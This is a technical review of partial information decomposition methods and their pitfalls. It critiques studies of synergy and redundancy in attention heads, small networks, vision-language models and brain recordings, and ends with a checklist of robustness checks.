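Reducing a vector to its length can discard all of its information about the target T. Suppose an attention head outputs a vector v when T is 1 and −v when T is 0. The output determines T, but its length is the same in both cases, so the length carries no information about T, alone or together with any other source.

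Two inequalities that Banerjee and colleagues proved for BROJA constrain these errors, and *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* relies on them. Replacing a source with a function of itself cannot increase that source's unique information or decrease the other source's. The other source's total information about the target stays the same, so redundancy cannot increase either. Synergy can increase, as in the first example, or decrease.

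Classifier outputs are a special case. If a classifier receives only X₁ and outputs the exact probability of each target value, those probabilities keep all the information that X₁ alone provides about the target, so BROJA's redundancy and unique information do not change. But synergy can still vanish. In the xor example, a classifier that receives only one input always outputs one half, so the two classifiers' outputs together carry no information about the target.

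### Small networks, analysed unit by unit

The earlier studies avoided summaries by keeping the networks small. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, treated every neuron of a layer as a separate source and the class label as the target. They trained classifiers on MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, using activations that could take only a few levels. Because the levels are part of the network, the mutual informations are finite, and a later layer cannot carry more information about the label than an earlier one, which is not guaranteed for binned activations.

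They summarised the atoms in a single number, the representational complexity. For each atom, take the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides it, and average these sizes with the atoms as weights:

```
C = Σ (size of smallest group) × atom / joint information
```

C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information and equals the number of neurons if only the whole layer provides any. It is 3 for three-bit parity and 1.71 under MMI for the three noisy readings in the previous section. If one unit has computed the xor of two others, C is 1 because that unit alone provides all the information.

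In both tasks, C fell from one hidden layer to the next and during training, so information about the label became available from fewer neurons at a time. Ehrlich and colleagues compared C with an earlier measure of higher-order interactions and with the local dimension of the activations. They also found that C differed between training and test images.

The definition of the atoms and the number of levels both affect how to read these values. The atoms are defined by shared exclusions, for which Ehrlich later developed the nearest-neighbour estimator described earlier. They can be negative, so C can differ from the intuitive count. For xor with two sources, the atoms given earlier make C 1.42, although neither source alone gives any information about the output. The number of levels determines how many images are needed. Under the rule of four samples per table entry, five neurons with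 four levels each and ten classes require 40,960 images, which MNIST can supply, but eight levels require 1.3 million. With too few images, limited-sampling bias would make C too high early in training and exaggerate its fall.

Larger layers have too many atoms for a direct calculation, so Ehrlich and colleagues either analysed subsets of neurons or combined neurons into groups and treated each group as one source. They proved bounds on the effect of grouping, which exist because information that requires m neurons must require at least m/g and at most m groups of g neurons.

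In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) used a different target from this work, the joint state of the next layer. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They ran the decomposition on all 45 pairs of neurons in a layer and averaged the atoms, and also ran it with all ten neurons as sources at once. They emphasise the results from the pairs.

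The simplest networks learned either COPY, which returns the first of two bits, or XOR, which tests whether the bits differ. Proca and colleagues trained each network with four levels of dropout, ranging from none to half of the neurons. Dropout silences random neurons at each training step. More dropout produced more redundancy in the hidden layers for both functions. In COPY networks, dropout also reduced the redundancy and synergy of the inputs, because the network stopped representing the second bit, which COPY doesn't use.

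They then silenced neurons in trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Performance fell faster when the most synergistic neurons were silenced first, especially for XOR. After training with dropout, COPY networks still worked until more than half of their neurons were silenced. In further experiments, synergy increased as a network learned several different tasks. These experiments used agents in a simulated 3D environment and tasks from cognitive neuroscience.

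Even networks as small as the logic-gate networks need careful data preparation. With four input patterns and no noise, a layer has at most four states. A neuron that responds differently to each pattern then identifies the pattern on its own, however small the differences between its responses. If every neuron does this, all the information is redundant. Positive synergy in such a network depends on noise in the data or on an estimator that treats similar activations as equal.

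### Attention heads reduced to their length

Language models have far too many units for these methods, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each attention head to the length of its output vector and applied the decomposition to pairs of heads. They used one response to each of about 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to creative writing. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the units were experts instead of heads. Experts are subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

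They kept two of the 16 atoms that ΦID gives for a pair of heads. Persistent synergy is information that two heads carry synergistically at one token and still carry synergistically at the next. Persistent redundancy is defined the same way. For each head, they averaged each measure over all pairs that include it, then ranked the heads by each average and subtracted one rank from the other. In Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with a public training history, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually during training.

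Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification. They don't report correcting for limited sampling or repeating the analysis with a second definition or estimator. Their methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas name MMI instead, and Rosas co-wrote the study.

The choice of MMI matters a great deal here, because under MMI two heads can have persistent synergy without interacting at all. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, apply the same method to mathematical reasoning and give the formulas. For a collection α of groups of heads at one token and a collection β at the next, the redundancy is

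```
R(α→β) = min I(A now; B next)      over all groups A in α and B in β
```

Persistent synergy combines 16 of these redundancies:

```
persistent synergy = Σ s(α) · s(β) · R(α→β)
with s = +1 for {12} and {1}{2},  s = −1 for {1} and {2}
```

Now suppose that the lengths of two heads are Gaussian and entirely independent of each other, and that each has a correlation of 0.6 between one token and the next. Each length then carries a = 0.32 bits about its own next value and nothing about the other's. Together they carry 2a = 0.64 bits. Nine of the redundancies are not zero:

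```
 {12}→{12}     +2a      {12}→{1}    −a      {12}→{2}    −a
 {12}→{1}{2}   +a       {1}→{12}    −a      {2}→{12}    −a
 {1}{2}→{12}   +a       {1}→{1}     +a      {2}→{2}     +a
```

They sum to 2a, so persistent synergy is 0.64 bits, which is all the information the pair carries about its future. Persistent redundancy is zero. Intuitively, 0.32 bits should stay unique to each head. MMI gives those two atoms too, but it also gives six other nonzero atoms, four of them negative, that together cancel the unique ones. The cause is the same as in the two-bit copy.

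If the two lengths are instead identical at every token, the formulas give 0.32 bits of persistent redundancy and no persistent synergy. The ranking therefore partly separates heads whose lengths rise and fall together from heads whose lengths vary independently. The middle layers may combine information from several heads, but they would also rank as synergistic if their heads varied more independently than those elsewhere. The Pythia result shows that the pattern is learned, which fits both explanations. One check would be to pair a head from one response with a head from another. These heads can't interact, so any persistent synergy between them would come from the measure or from limited sampling.

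Zhang and colleagues ran the method on ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and let each model write up to 2,048 tokens per answer. They used a Gaussian estimator with MMI and a delay of one token. Before estimating, they standardised each series of lengths, which does not affect Gaussian mutual information. They describe no bias correction. They excluded pairs with fewer than five time steps, but five steps give only four transitions, too few for a finite estimate with four variables. Most answers are probably long enough to avoid this problem, but ten questions are a small sample of texts.

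In all five models with reported results, the synergistic heads were concentrated away from the outermost layers. Their position varied, with Qwen3-4B having them in the early to middle layers and Qwen3-14B having them across a wider range. How synergy changed with depth also depended on how the activations were summarized. Synergy increased gradually up to the later middle layers when the summary was the length of the MLP output (the MLP is the feed-forward part of each layer), but formed a distinct peak in those layers when it was the length of the combined attention and MLP output.

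This study's better evidence that the middle layers matter comes from tests that use whole vectors and no PID. Zhang and colleagues built sequences with the same pattern from different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear classifier to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The classifier did best on what the middle layers add to the model's internal state, where the identity of the latest word was harder to recover. This supports the view that the middle layers represent abstract patterns, but does not show that they do so through synergy between heads.

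### Embeddings, clusters and masked inputs

The reasoning-step study from the start of this section decomposes text instead of activations. Its sources are the current step of a written solution and all the steps before it, and its target is the final answer. A separate small language model turns each into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers sort these vectors into ten clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points, and compute BROJA from the cluster labels.

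A single solution gives only one sample, so another language model rewrote each problem up to 50 times with different numbers and the same steps. The decomposition therefore describes how steps and answers vary together when the numbers change, not what the original model computed internally.

Fifty samples are very few, since the sample-size rule requires 4,000 for ten clusters per variable. If all three variables were unrelated and every cluster equally common, the plugin estimates from 50 samples would average about 2.8 bits for the joint information and 1.2 bits for each source. Estimated synergy would then exceed estimated redundancy by about 0.4 bits through chance alone.

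For a few worked examples, the researchers used 1,000 samples, and for one of these they also varied the number of clusters. They conclude that the overall trends are stable. In every comparison, the largest atom did remain the same, but synergy at one step rose from 0.12 to 0.34 as the number of clusters went from 10 to 20. The sizes also matter for the study's main index, which calls a step repetitive if this difference is positive:

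```
index = redundancy − η × max(unique information of current step, synergy)
```

The following values are for the fifth step of that solution. The last column uses η = 1.25, as the researchers did for this example.

| Clusters | Redundancy | Unique to current step | Synergy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.01 |

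Using 20 clusters left the atoms in the same order but changed the decision based on them, so the step no longer counts as repetitive.

The index still has some practical value. On a benchmark with human-checked labels for redundant steps, it was right 61.9% of the time, about ten percentage points better than embedding similarity. The number of repetitive steps in a solution also correlated strongly with its length, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 on GSM8K. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a solution with more steps has more chances to contain a repetitive one.

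For vision-language models, which answer questions about images, the image and the text are the obvious two sources. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, averaged the embeddings of all image tokens to get one source and those of all text tokens to get the other. The target was the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question with two to four options. They applied the BATCH estimator to 26 models and four datasets, training the estimator's networks on 1,500 to 3,246 questions and computing the atoms from another 500 to 1,083.

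BATCH also requires a prediction of the answer from each source alone. Xiu and colleagues obtained this by replacing all of the other source's embeddings with random noise of a similar scale and recording the model's answer. If the model gave none of the options much probability, they used equal probabilities instead.

This procedure alters the model's input, so its result can differ from the pairwise distributions that BROJA requires. Suppose a model names the object in the image and ignores the wording of the question, but gives every option the same probability when the text is noise. In normal use, the image alone determines its answers, so the information is unique to the image. In the masked test, neither the image nor the text appears to carry information, so all the information counts as synergy. Xiu and colleagues found that redundancy and the unique information of the image were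 small throughout. This may be because real models combine the two sources heavily, but the masking could produce the same result, and they list its approximate nature as a limitation.

Models with more synergy were more accurate on two of the datasets, which test general visual reasoning and the ability to tell whether an object is present, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. The correlations were weaker, at 0.36 and 0.43, on the other two, which include medical questions. Some model families consistently had more synergy and others more unique information from the text. During the training of LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while the model learned to align images with text and rose when it learned to follow instructions about images.

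Xiu and colleagues tested other ways to summarise the embeddings and three thresholds for low-confidence answers. They also removed the image and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Models with more estimated synergy lost more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two datasets. This confirms that the estimate reflects reliance on the image, but not that the reliance is synergistic, because a model with unique information from the image would also lose accuracy without it. The synergy estimate and the accuracy loss also share a step, since both compare answers with and without a usable image.

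### A ceiling at ln 500

The most extreme effect of a summary appears in Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. Bouchaffra treats attention heads as players in a game and, after some simplifications, scores each group of heads by its joint entropy. For two and three heads, the interactions are

```
pair:    Hᵢ + Hⱼ − Hᵢⱼ
triple:  Hᵢⱼ + Hᵢₖ + Hⱼₖ − Hᵢ − Hⱼ − Hₖ − Hᵢⱼₖ
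```

The pair value is the mutual information between two heads. A negative triple value means that redundancy outweighs synergy.

The data were 500 examples from GSM8K. For each token, Bouchaffra recorded which position the head attended to most, and treated the whole sequence of positions as one symbol. A sequence of dozens of positions almost never repeats exactly in another problem. If all 500 symbols differ, the plugin entropy is ln 500 = 6.215 nats. The joint entropy of two heads is also ln 500, so their estimated mutual information is

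```
ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.215
```

Bouchaffra reports this value for nearly all pairs of heads in the first layer of BERT and interprets it as high, uniform redundancy. But it is the maximum possible for the number of examples. A random serial number for each example would have the same mutual information with every head. With 1,000 examples and no repeated symbols, all the values would rise to 6.908.

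This explanation also fits the small deviations from 6.215. If four pairs of examples share a symbol in one head, that head's entropy falls by 4 × (2/500) × ln 2 = 0.011, to 6.204, and Bouchaffra gives 6.204 as an example of sampling noise. One passage of the paper describes the symbol as a single position instead of a sequence. But single positions could give an entropy of 6.215 only if all 500 examples had different ones, and the problems are usually far shorter than 500 tokens.

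The triple values have the same origin. In the first layer of GPT-2, head 1 has a lower entropy than the other heads, probably because it often repeats a pattern. If this entropy is h and all the other entropies and joint entropies are at the ceiling, every pair that includes head 1 has a value of h, and every triple that includes it has a value of −h. The reported pair values range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the value for heads 0, 1 and 2 is −5.403. For triples of heads at the ceiling, the formula gives −6.215. Every triple is therefore negative because there are too few examples for such detailed symbols, so the negative values are not evidence of redundancy between heads.

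Nevertheless, pruning based on these values worked. Bouchaffra scored each head by its own entropy plus half the sum of its pair values, then removed the lowest-scoring heads. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 after random removal. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. Near the ceiling, the score mainly reflects a head's own entropy; for head 1 in the first layer, it is about 6.5 times h. The experiment is therefore evidence that heads with repetitive attention patterns matter less than average, even though the interactions in the score are artefacts.

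### What ablation tests

The studies that rank heads by synergy rely on the same kind of evidence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads in order of rank and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on text that the intact model had written. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed these probabilities more than removing heads in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B and tested it on GSM8K.

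These results are good evidence that the rankings identify heads the model depends on, since two groups obtained them with different models and tests. But the top-ranked heads come mostly from the middle layers, while the random selection draws from all the layers included, so layer alone could explain the difference between removing top-ranked heads and removing random ones. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the first and last layers. A stricter control would compare each removed head with a random head from the same layer.

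Removing one head at a time also cannot separate synergy from unique information. Suppose two sources provide one bit about a target. The table shows whether the bit survives removing one source or both.

| Type of information | Remove X₁ | Remove X₂ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to X₁ | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Synergistic | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Redundant | Kept | Kept | Lost |

Removing X₁ gives the same result in the first two rows. This matters in the opening example of this section, where the estimate shows one bit of synergy between X₁ and K after the first coordinate of X₁ is dropped from the data. Removing X₁ from the network destroys that bit, which seems to confirm the estimate, but removing K would refute it because the full X₁ still contains T. An experiment on heads would have to remove each head in a pair separately, then both together, and compare the losses. Later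 layers in a real network may also react to the unusual input they receive when a head outputs zero, which complicates the comparison.

Besides ablating heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads, with five runs for each selection. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave accuracy on MATH about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half, and about 5.0 higher than training the more redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, there was no significant difference. The reinforcement learning result makes the ranking useful for choosing which heads to train, but here too the selected heads differ in depth as well as in estimated synergy.

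Testing the estimate itself requires repeating it with different analysis choices. Riedl and Rosas describe an example from Riedl's work on groups of ten language-model agents. The agents propose numbers that must add up to a hidden total, and the only feedback they get is whether the sum is too high or too low. Riedl repeated the analysis with three targets, with both I_min and MMI, and with several methods of bias correction, and found synergy each time.

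## Comparing definitions and estimators on the same data

Both definitions in Riedl's check led to the same conclusion. *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions* (Kay, Schulz and Phillips, 2022) applied each of five definitions to the same recordings. All five led to the same conclusion about synergy, but not about redundancy.

### Five definitions and fifteen neurons

The recordings come from 15 pyramidal cells in rat cortex. These cells receive input through basal dendrites near the cell body and apical dendrites far from it. Experimenters injected currents into the cell body, as a stand-in for basal input, and into the apical dendrite. They recorded each cell's spikes under 25 to 49 combinations of current strengths. They then repeated the measurements while a drug, baclofen, inhibited the apical dendrite, to test whether this inhibition makes the two inputs interact less.

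The two currents are the sources, and the number of spikes in each 120-millisecond window is the target. Kay and colleagues sorted each current into four quantile bins and the spike count into 0, 1, and 2 or more. They chose the window length that maximised the estimated joint information, which may favour a length where the estimate has more upward bias. But all five definitions use the same tables, so the differences between their results cannot come from the estimator.

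The comparison included BROJA, shared exclusions and three other definitions. Dependency constraints (I_dep) derives unique information from how a source's information changes as more dependencies between the variables are included. Common change in surprisal (I_ccs) works sample by sample and counts the changes in surprise that the sources have in common. Pointwise PID (I_pm) separates informative from misinformative contributions, as shared exclusions does. I_ccs, I_pm and shared exclusions can all give negative atoms.

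The table gives medians over the 15 cells, as percentages of the joint information. The value without baclofen comes before the arrow.

| Definition | Synergy | Redundancy | Change in redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 38.6 → 21.1 | 11.9 → 5.0 | Significant fall |
| I_dep | 32.2 → 17.7 | 5.4 → 2.7 | Significant fall |
| I_ccs | 34.3 → 23.2 | 7.4 → 4.7 | Significant fall |
| I_pm | 112.4 → 106.3 | 86.6 → 88.4 | Not significant |
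| Shared exclusions | 65.1 → 58.7 | 38.3 → 42.9 | Significant rise |

Synergy fell significantly under every definition, although its size before the drug ranged from 32% to 112%. (It can exceed 100% because other atoms are negative.) Redundancy fell, stayed the same or rose, depending on the definition.

The agreement on synergy is less impressive than it looks, because synergy minus redundancy, the co-information, is the same under all five definitions. Its median fell from 26.9% to 13.6%. Within cells, the median change under BROJA was −14.9 points for synergy and −7.4 for redundancy. Under shared exclusions, the changes were −4.3 and +2.7. In both cases, the difference between synergy and redundancy fell by about seven points. Under any definition, synergy could have risen only if redundancy had risen by more than about seven points.

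The basal input's unique information exceeded the apical input's by 44.6% of the joint information without baclofen and by 74.5% with it. This gap is the same under every definition because it equals the difference between the two single-source informations. The definitions disagree, however, about how much unique information each input has. Without baclofen, the apical input's unique information had a median of 0.7% under BROJA, −24.2% under shared exclusions and −67.8% under I_pm. Kay and colleagues conclude that the apical input mainly amplifies the effect of the basal input. That conclusion requires apical unique information near zero, which only BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs yield.

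In the same comparison on a simulated cell with 651 combinations of basal and apical input, synergy was the largest atom under all five definitions. Its share of the joint information ranged from about 46% under I_ccs to 76% under I_pm. The co-information implies a share of at least 41% under any definition with nonnegative atoms. Each combination of inputs occurs only once in the table, so the inputs fully determine the output there, and any randomness in the cell's response would count as information.

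In both datasets, I_ccs gave values close to those of BROJA and I_dep, which would have been hard to predict from its formal properties. The 2026 review by Liardi and colleagues groups the 19 definitions by about 20 such properties and places I_ccs with I_pm and shared exclusions, far from BROJA and I_dep. BROJA has 16 of the properties, more than any other definition, and I_ccs has five, the fewest. The review did not compare the definitions on data, so it cannot show how often formal differences matter in practice.

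### What definitions must agree on

Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work out which conclusions are certain to agree. Let c be the co-information. (They use the opposite sign.) Every nonnegative decomposition with two sources then has the form

```
S = max(c, 0) + δ         R = max(−c, 0) + δ
U_X = I(M;X) − R          U_Y = I(M;Y) − R
```

The definitions differ only in δ, the amount by which synergy and redundancy both exceed the minimum that the co-information allows. Van Santen and colleagues call δ the overlap. MMI always has the largest possible overlap. The smallest possible overlap is zero, in which case at most one of synergy and redundancy is positive. This case matches Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the importance of features in a prediction.

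I_dep and BROJA lie in between, always in the same order:

```
0 = δ(Hi-Fi) ≤ δ(I_dep) ≤ δ(BROJA) ≤ δ(MMI)
```

For example, suppose the target is 1 when two independent fair bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The synergy is 0.19 bits under Hi-Fi, 0.27 under I_dep, and 0.50 under both BROJA and MMI. The redundancy is 0 bits under Hi-Fi, 0.08 under I_dep, and 0.31 under both BROJA and MMI.

Van Santen and colleagues found no violation of this order in 800 random distributions. They also measured where each definition falls on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (MMI). BROJA's median position was 1.00 when the variables had two values and 0.63 when they had three. A comparison of BROJA with MMI on binarised activations may therefore find little difference only because the variables are binary. I_dep was much closer to no overlap, with medians between 0.13 and 0.23.

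*Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (September 2026) tests whether many psychological symptoms can be compressed into one source without distorting the decomposition. For reference, it computes full decompositions under five definitions, on 83 datasets with three sources, 79 with four and 77 with five, and reports that the qualitative patterns were consistent across definitions. Van Santen and colleagues point out that part of this consistency is automatic, because whether synergy or redundancy dominates in a pair depends only on the sign of the co-information. Agreement on how pairs rank by their share of synergy is more informative, because that ranking can change with the definition.

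MMI gives the most synergy of any nonnegative definition, contrary to the benchmark's suggestion that MMI, its main definition, may underestimate synergy. Van Santen and colleagues simulated binary targets whose log-odds were a weighted sum of the sources, with no interaction term. MMI synergy exceeded 1% of the joint information in 86% of these systems, and 68% of the MMI synergy was overlap, which another nonnegative definition could set to zero.

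One part of synergy, the three-way information, can be tested statistically. It is the difference between the highest entropy possible for any distribution with the same pair distributions, (M,X), (M,Y) and (X,Y), and the entropy of the real distribution. It is one bit for xor and for the bit example at the start, whose co-information is zero. I_dep, BROJA, I_min and MMI all give at least this much synergy. The plugin estimate is positive in almost any finite sample, so Van Santen and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test, a standard way to check whether a simpler model fits as well. In their simulations with 2,000 samples, the test reliably detected three-way information of 0.01 bits or more. Gaussian variables have no three-way information, so a covariance fit cannot provide evidence of it.

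### The brain's gradient from redundancy to synergy

The best-known map of synergy in the brain is in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, by Luppi, Mediano and colleagues. They applied ΦID to functional MRI recordings from every pair of 232 brain regions. Redundancy was most prominent in sensory and motor areas, while synergy was relatively more important in association areas, including the default mode network, a group of regions most active at rest. The attention-head study in the previous section follows a similar design.

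*Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as a case where several definitions gave qualitatively similar results. Measures outside PID give further support. *Gradients of O-information highlight synergy and redundancy in physiological applications* examines how the O-information changes when one part of the system is added to the rest. It found that the default network was the least redundant and the somatosensory network was among the most redundant, in line with the map by Luppi and colleagues. It also cites a similar gradient from partial entropy decomposition, which splits the total entropy of a set of variables and has no target.

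This agreement is better evidence that sensory areas are redundant than that association areas are synergistic. The O-information needs no definition of redundancy, so its result for sensory areas cannot be a side effect of one. But a network can be the least redundant because its regions vary independently, which gives an O-information of zero. Under MMI, ΦID assigns persistent synergy to such regions, as in the example with two independent attention heads. Showing that association areas combine information would require a definition that assigns no synergy to independent regions.

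An earlier study, *Interaction Information Along Lifespan of the Resting Brain Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion about the default mode network. It divides the brain into 20 modules, covers people aged 10 to 80, and finds that this network has a major redundant role. Its measure is the co-information, which does not depend on how redundancy is defined, so a new definition would not change the result. The two studies also used different participants and different divisions of the brain. Analyzing the same recordings with both methods would show which difference matters.

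### When the total information changes

Synergy and redundancy also depend on how much information there is in total. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian system in which only the noise varies:

```
T = 0.5·X + 0.5·Y + noise of variance g
```

X and Y each have a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10. The target is one-dimensional, so MMI and BROJA agree, and the atoms are

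```
R = ½ log₂[ (15 + g)/(3.75 + g) ]      S = ½ log₂( 1 + 3.75/g )
```

The sources are equally informative, so neither has unique information. The table gives the results in bits.

| Noise variance g | Joint information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

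The system changes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant as the noise grows, although X and Y contribute to the target in the same way throughout. As in the earlier example of a noisy sum, synergy has no upper limit, while redundancy is limited, here to one bit.

Switching definitions doesn't help, because the co-information itself changes sign at g = 1.875. Dividing each atom by the joint information, the usual way to compare systems, doesn't help either, because the atoms don't all grow in proportion to the joint information (last column).

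The effect is general. Liardi and colleagues drew 10,000 random Gaussian systems with a joint information of 1.44 bits and another 10,000 with 4.33 bits. Unique information dominated in most of the first group and synergy in the second. The relation between the atoms and the joint information became even less linear when each source had more dimensions. If the units of a network become more informative about a target during training, synergy can therefore overtake redundancy without any change in how the units combine.

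### Null-model normalisation

Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each system with random systems that carry the same total information. For Gaussian variables, the procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the joint information and the atoms of the real system.
2. Draw a random system of the same size. The weights that link the sources to the target come from a standard normal distribution, and the covariances of the sources and of the noise come from a Wishart distribution, a standard distribution over covariance matrices.
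3. Adjust the noise strength g until the random system has the same joint information as the real one. With A for the weights, Σ_S for the covariance of the sources, Σ_N for that of the noise and the information in nats, this means solving

```
det( I + (1/g) · Σ_N⁻¹ A Σ_S Aᵀ ) = exp( 2 × joint information )
```

4. Decompose the random system with the same definition, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
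5. For each atom, report the share of random systems in which it is smaller than in the real system.

(The published equation has a minus sign in the exponent. With that sign it has no solution, because the determinant is always at least 1.)

A normalised synergy of 0.9 means that the system has more synergy than 90% of random systems with the same total. In the example above, the normalised atoms hardly changed as g rose from 1 to 100. In systems built to be mainly redundant, unique or synergistic, the corresponding atom scored close to 1 at every noise level. The method was less stable with I_dep, where normalised synergy dropped abruptly once the raw synergy reached zero.

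Liardi and colleagues then reanalysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from people on LSD (15 people), ketamine (19) or psilocybin (14), and from the same people on a placebo. For each person and condition, they drew 1,000 random sets of ten brain regions and split each set into two groups. They applied MMI with the past activity of the two groups as the sources and the future activity of all ten regions as the target.

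The three ways of reporting the atoms led to three different conclusions. In bits, every atom was lower under all three drugs than under placebo, because the joint information was lower. As shares of the joint information, most atoms did not differ significantly, and the few differences varied between drugs. After null-model normalisation, synergy was higher and redundancy lower under all three drugs. The first and last results are compatible because the drugs reduced the amount of synergy, but by less than expected in random systems with the same fall in total information.

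MMI is a questionable choice for a ten-dimensional target because it counts independent information as both redundant and synergistic. However, normalised synergy was also higher under all three drugs with I_dep, which assigns no redundancy to independent sources in the two-bit copy. The rise in synergy is therefore unlikely to come from MMI's flaw alone.

Normalisation also made the definitions agree more closely. The table gives the correlation between MMI and I_ccs across participants, using each participant's difference between drug and placebo. The first number in each cell is for atoms divided by the joint information, and the second is for atoms normalised with the null model.

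| Drug | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 0.07 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 0.72 |
| Ketamine | 0.22 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.76 |
| Psilocybin | −0.44 → 0.79 | −0.15 → 0.76 |

All six correlations rose, three of them significantly. The improvement was weaker between MMI and I_dep, where the correlation for synergy under psilocybin fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.58. Greater agreement also does not prove that the normalised values are right. Both definitions use the same joint information to choose the random systems, so an unsuitable set of random systems could push both results in the same direction.

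The method's main weakness is the choice of random systems, and Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a biologically realistic null model would be. Nobody knows what a realistic one would be for trained networks either, since their weights are far from random. In simulations, it is safer to equalise the total information directly, as Liardi and colleagues did in their work on M-information by rescaling each system so that all had the same mutual information between past and future. This is rarely possible with real data, but researchers can at least report the joint information alongside the atoms.

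### Choosing a definition by its purpose

Kay and colleagues advise computing several decompositions and giving more weight to findings on which the definitions agree, provided these definitions also behave as expected on simple examples. They reason that nobody knows the true atoms of a real neuron.

The strict version, which requires synergy under every nonnegative definition, defeats the purpose of PID because it amounts to requiring a positive co-information. Hi-Fi is one of these nonnegative definitions, and its synergy is positive only when the co-information is. The bit example would always fail because its synergy and redundancy cancel.

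A majority vote is no better, because the result depends on which definitions are included, and many of them are related. Lyu and colleagues examined a small system in which each source alone reveals the target in different cases, so intuitively both have unique information. The sources have no unique information under I_min, MMI and BROJA, but they have some under I_ccs and I_pm. The first three agree partly because they share the assumption that redundancy depends only on the two source–target distributions, so their agreement should not count as three independent votes.

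It makes sense to choose a definition that fits the question, ideally before seeing the results. BROJA suits questions about whether one group of units would be more useful than another for some decision. Shared exclusions and I_pm suit questions about misleading information in individual samples. They are also the only two of the 19 definitions in the 2026 review that obey a chain rule for the target, but their atoms can be negative.

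For time series whose target is the joint future of the sources, the review by Liardi and colleagues suggests first deciding what independent sources should provide. Expecting them to provide only unique information, as in the example with two independent attention heads, rules out MMI and I_min. Studies of brains and language models nevertheless often use MMI for such targets.

After choosing a definition, it is still useful to compare it with a second one to find out which assumption a conclusion depends on. If synergy rises under BROJA but falls under shared exclusions, the BROJA result can still be valid as a statement about decisions.

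### Checks for a reported result

The following checks need no knowledge of the true atoms, except the last, which uses artificial data.

1. Apply an invertible function to each unit separately, such as a cube, and run the whole analysis again. Nearly all definitions give the same atoms before and after, so any change comes from the bins or the fitted distribution. A Gaussian fit to the raw values can fail this check, as the earlier example with exponentials shows. The exception is shared exclusions for continuous variables, which depends on scale by definition. Methods that begin by ranking the data always pass, so for them the check shows nothing about whether the rest of the analysis is sound.

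2. Use half of the data. Limited-sampling bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, so halving the sample doubles it. If synergy rises from 0.30 to 0.40 bits, about 0.10 bits of the original estimate were probably bias. If an estimate of mutual information instead falls by almost exactly one bit, it is probably at the ceiling of log₂ N, and its value reflects the number of samples. For language models, the halves should contain different texts.

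3. Change the bins in two ways. Changing their number alters both the binned variables and the bias, so it can't show which of the two caused a difference. Shifting the boundaries while keeping the number fixed leaves the bias about the same and mainly tests the effect of the binning. The amounts will usually change either way. What matters is whether the claimed difference, for example between early and late layers, keeps its sign.

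4. If the study used MMI, repeat it with BROJA and a target of several dimensions. With a Gaussian fit and a one-dimensional target, the two are identical, so their agreement is not evidence. With a vector target they can give opposite trends, as in the rotation example. The closed-form solution makes this check fast for Gaussian fits. It is unnecessary if the claim is only that synergy exceeds redundancy, because the answer cannot change.

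5. Run the same code on artificial data with known atoms, using the same number of samples, units and bins as the real study. One dataset should contain no information about the target, to reveal bias. Another should be purely redundant, to show whether the analysis invents synergy. A third should contain xor-like synergy, which a Gaussian fit will miss. The last two should have about the same joint information as the real data, because both the bias and the balance between the atoms depend on it. If successive samples in the real data are correlated, those in the artificial data should be too, or the test will make the estimator look more accurate than it is.
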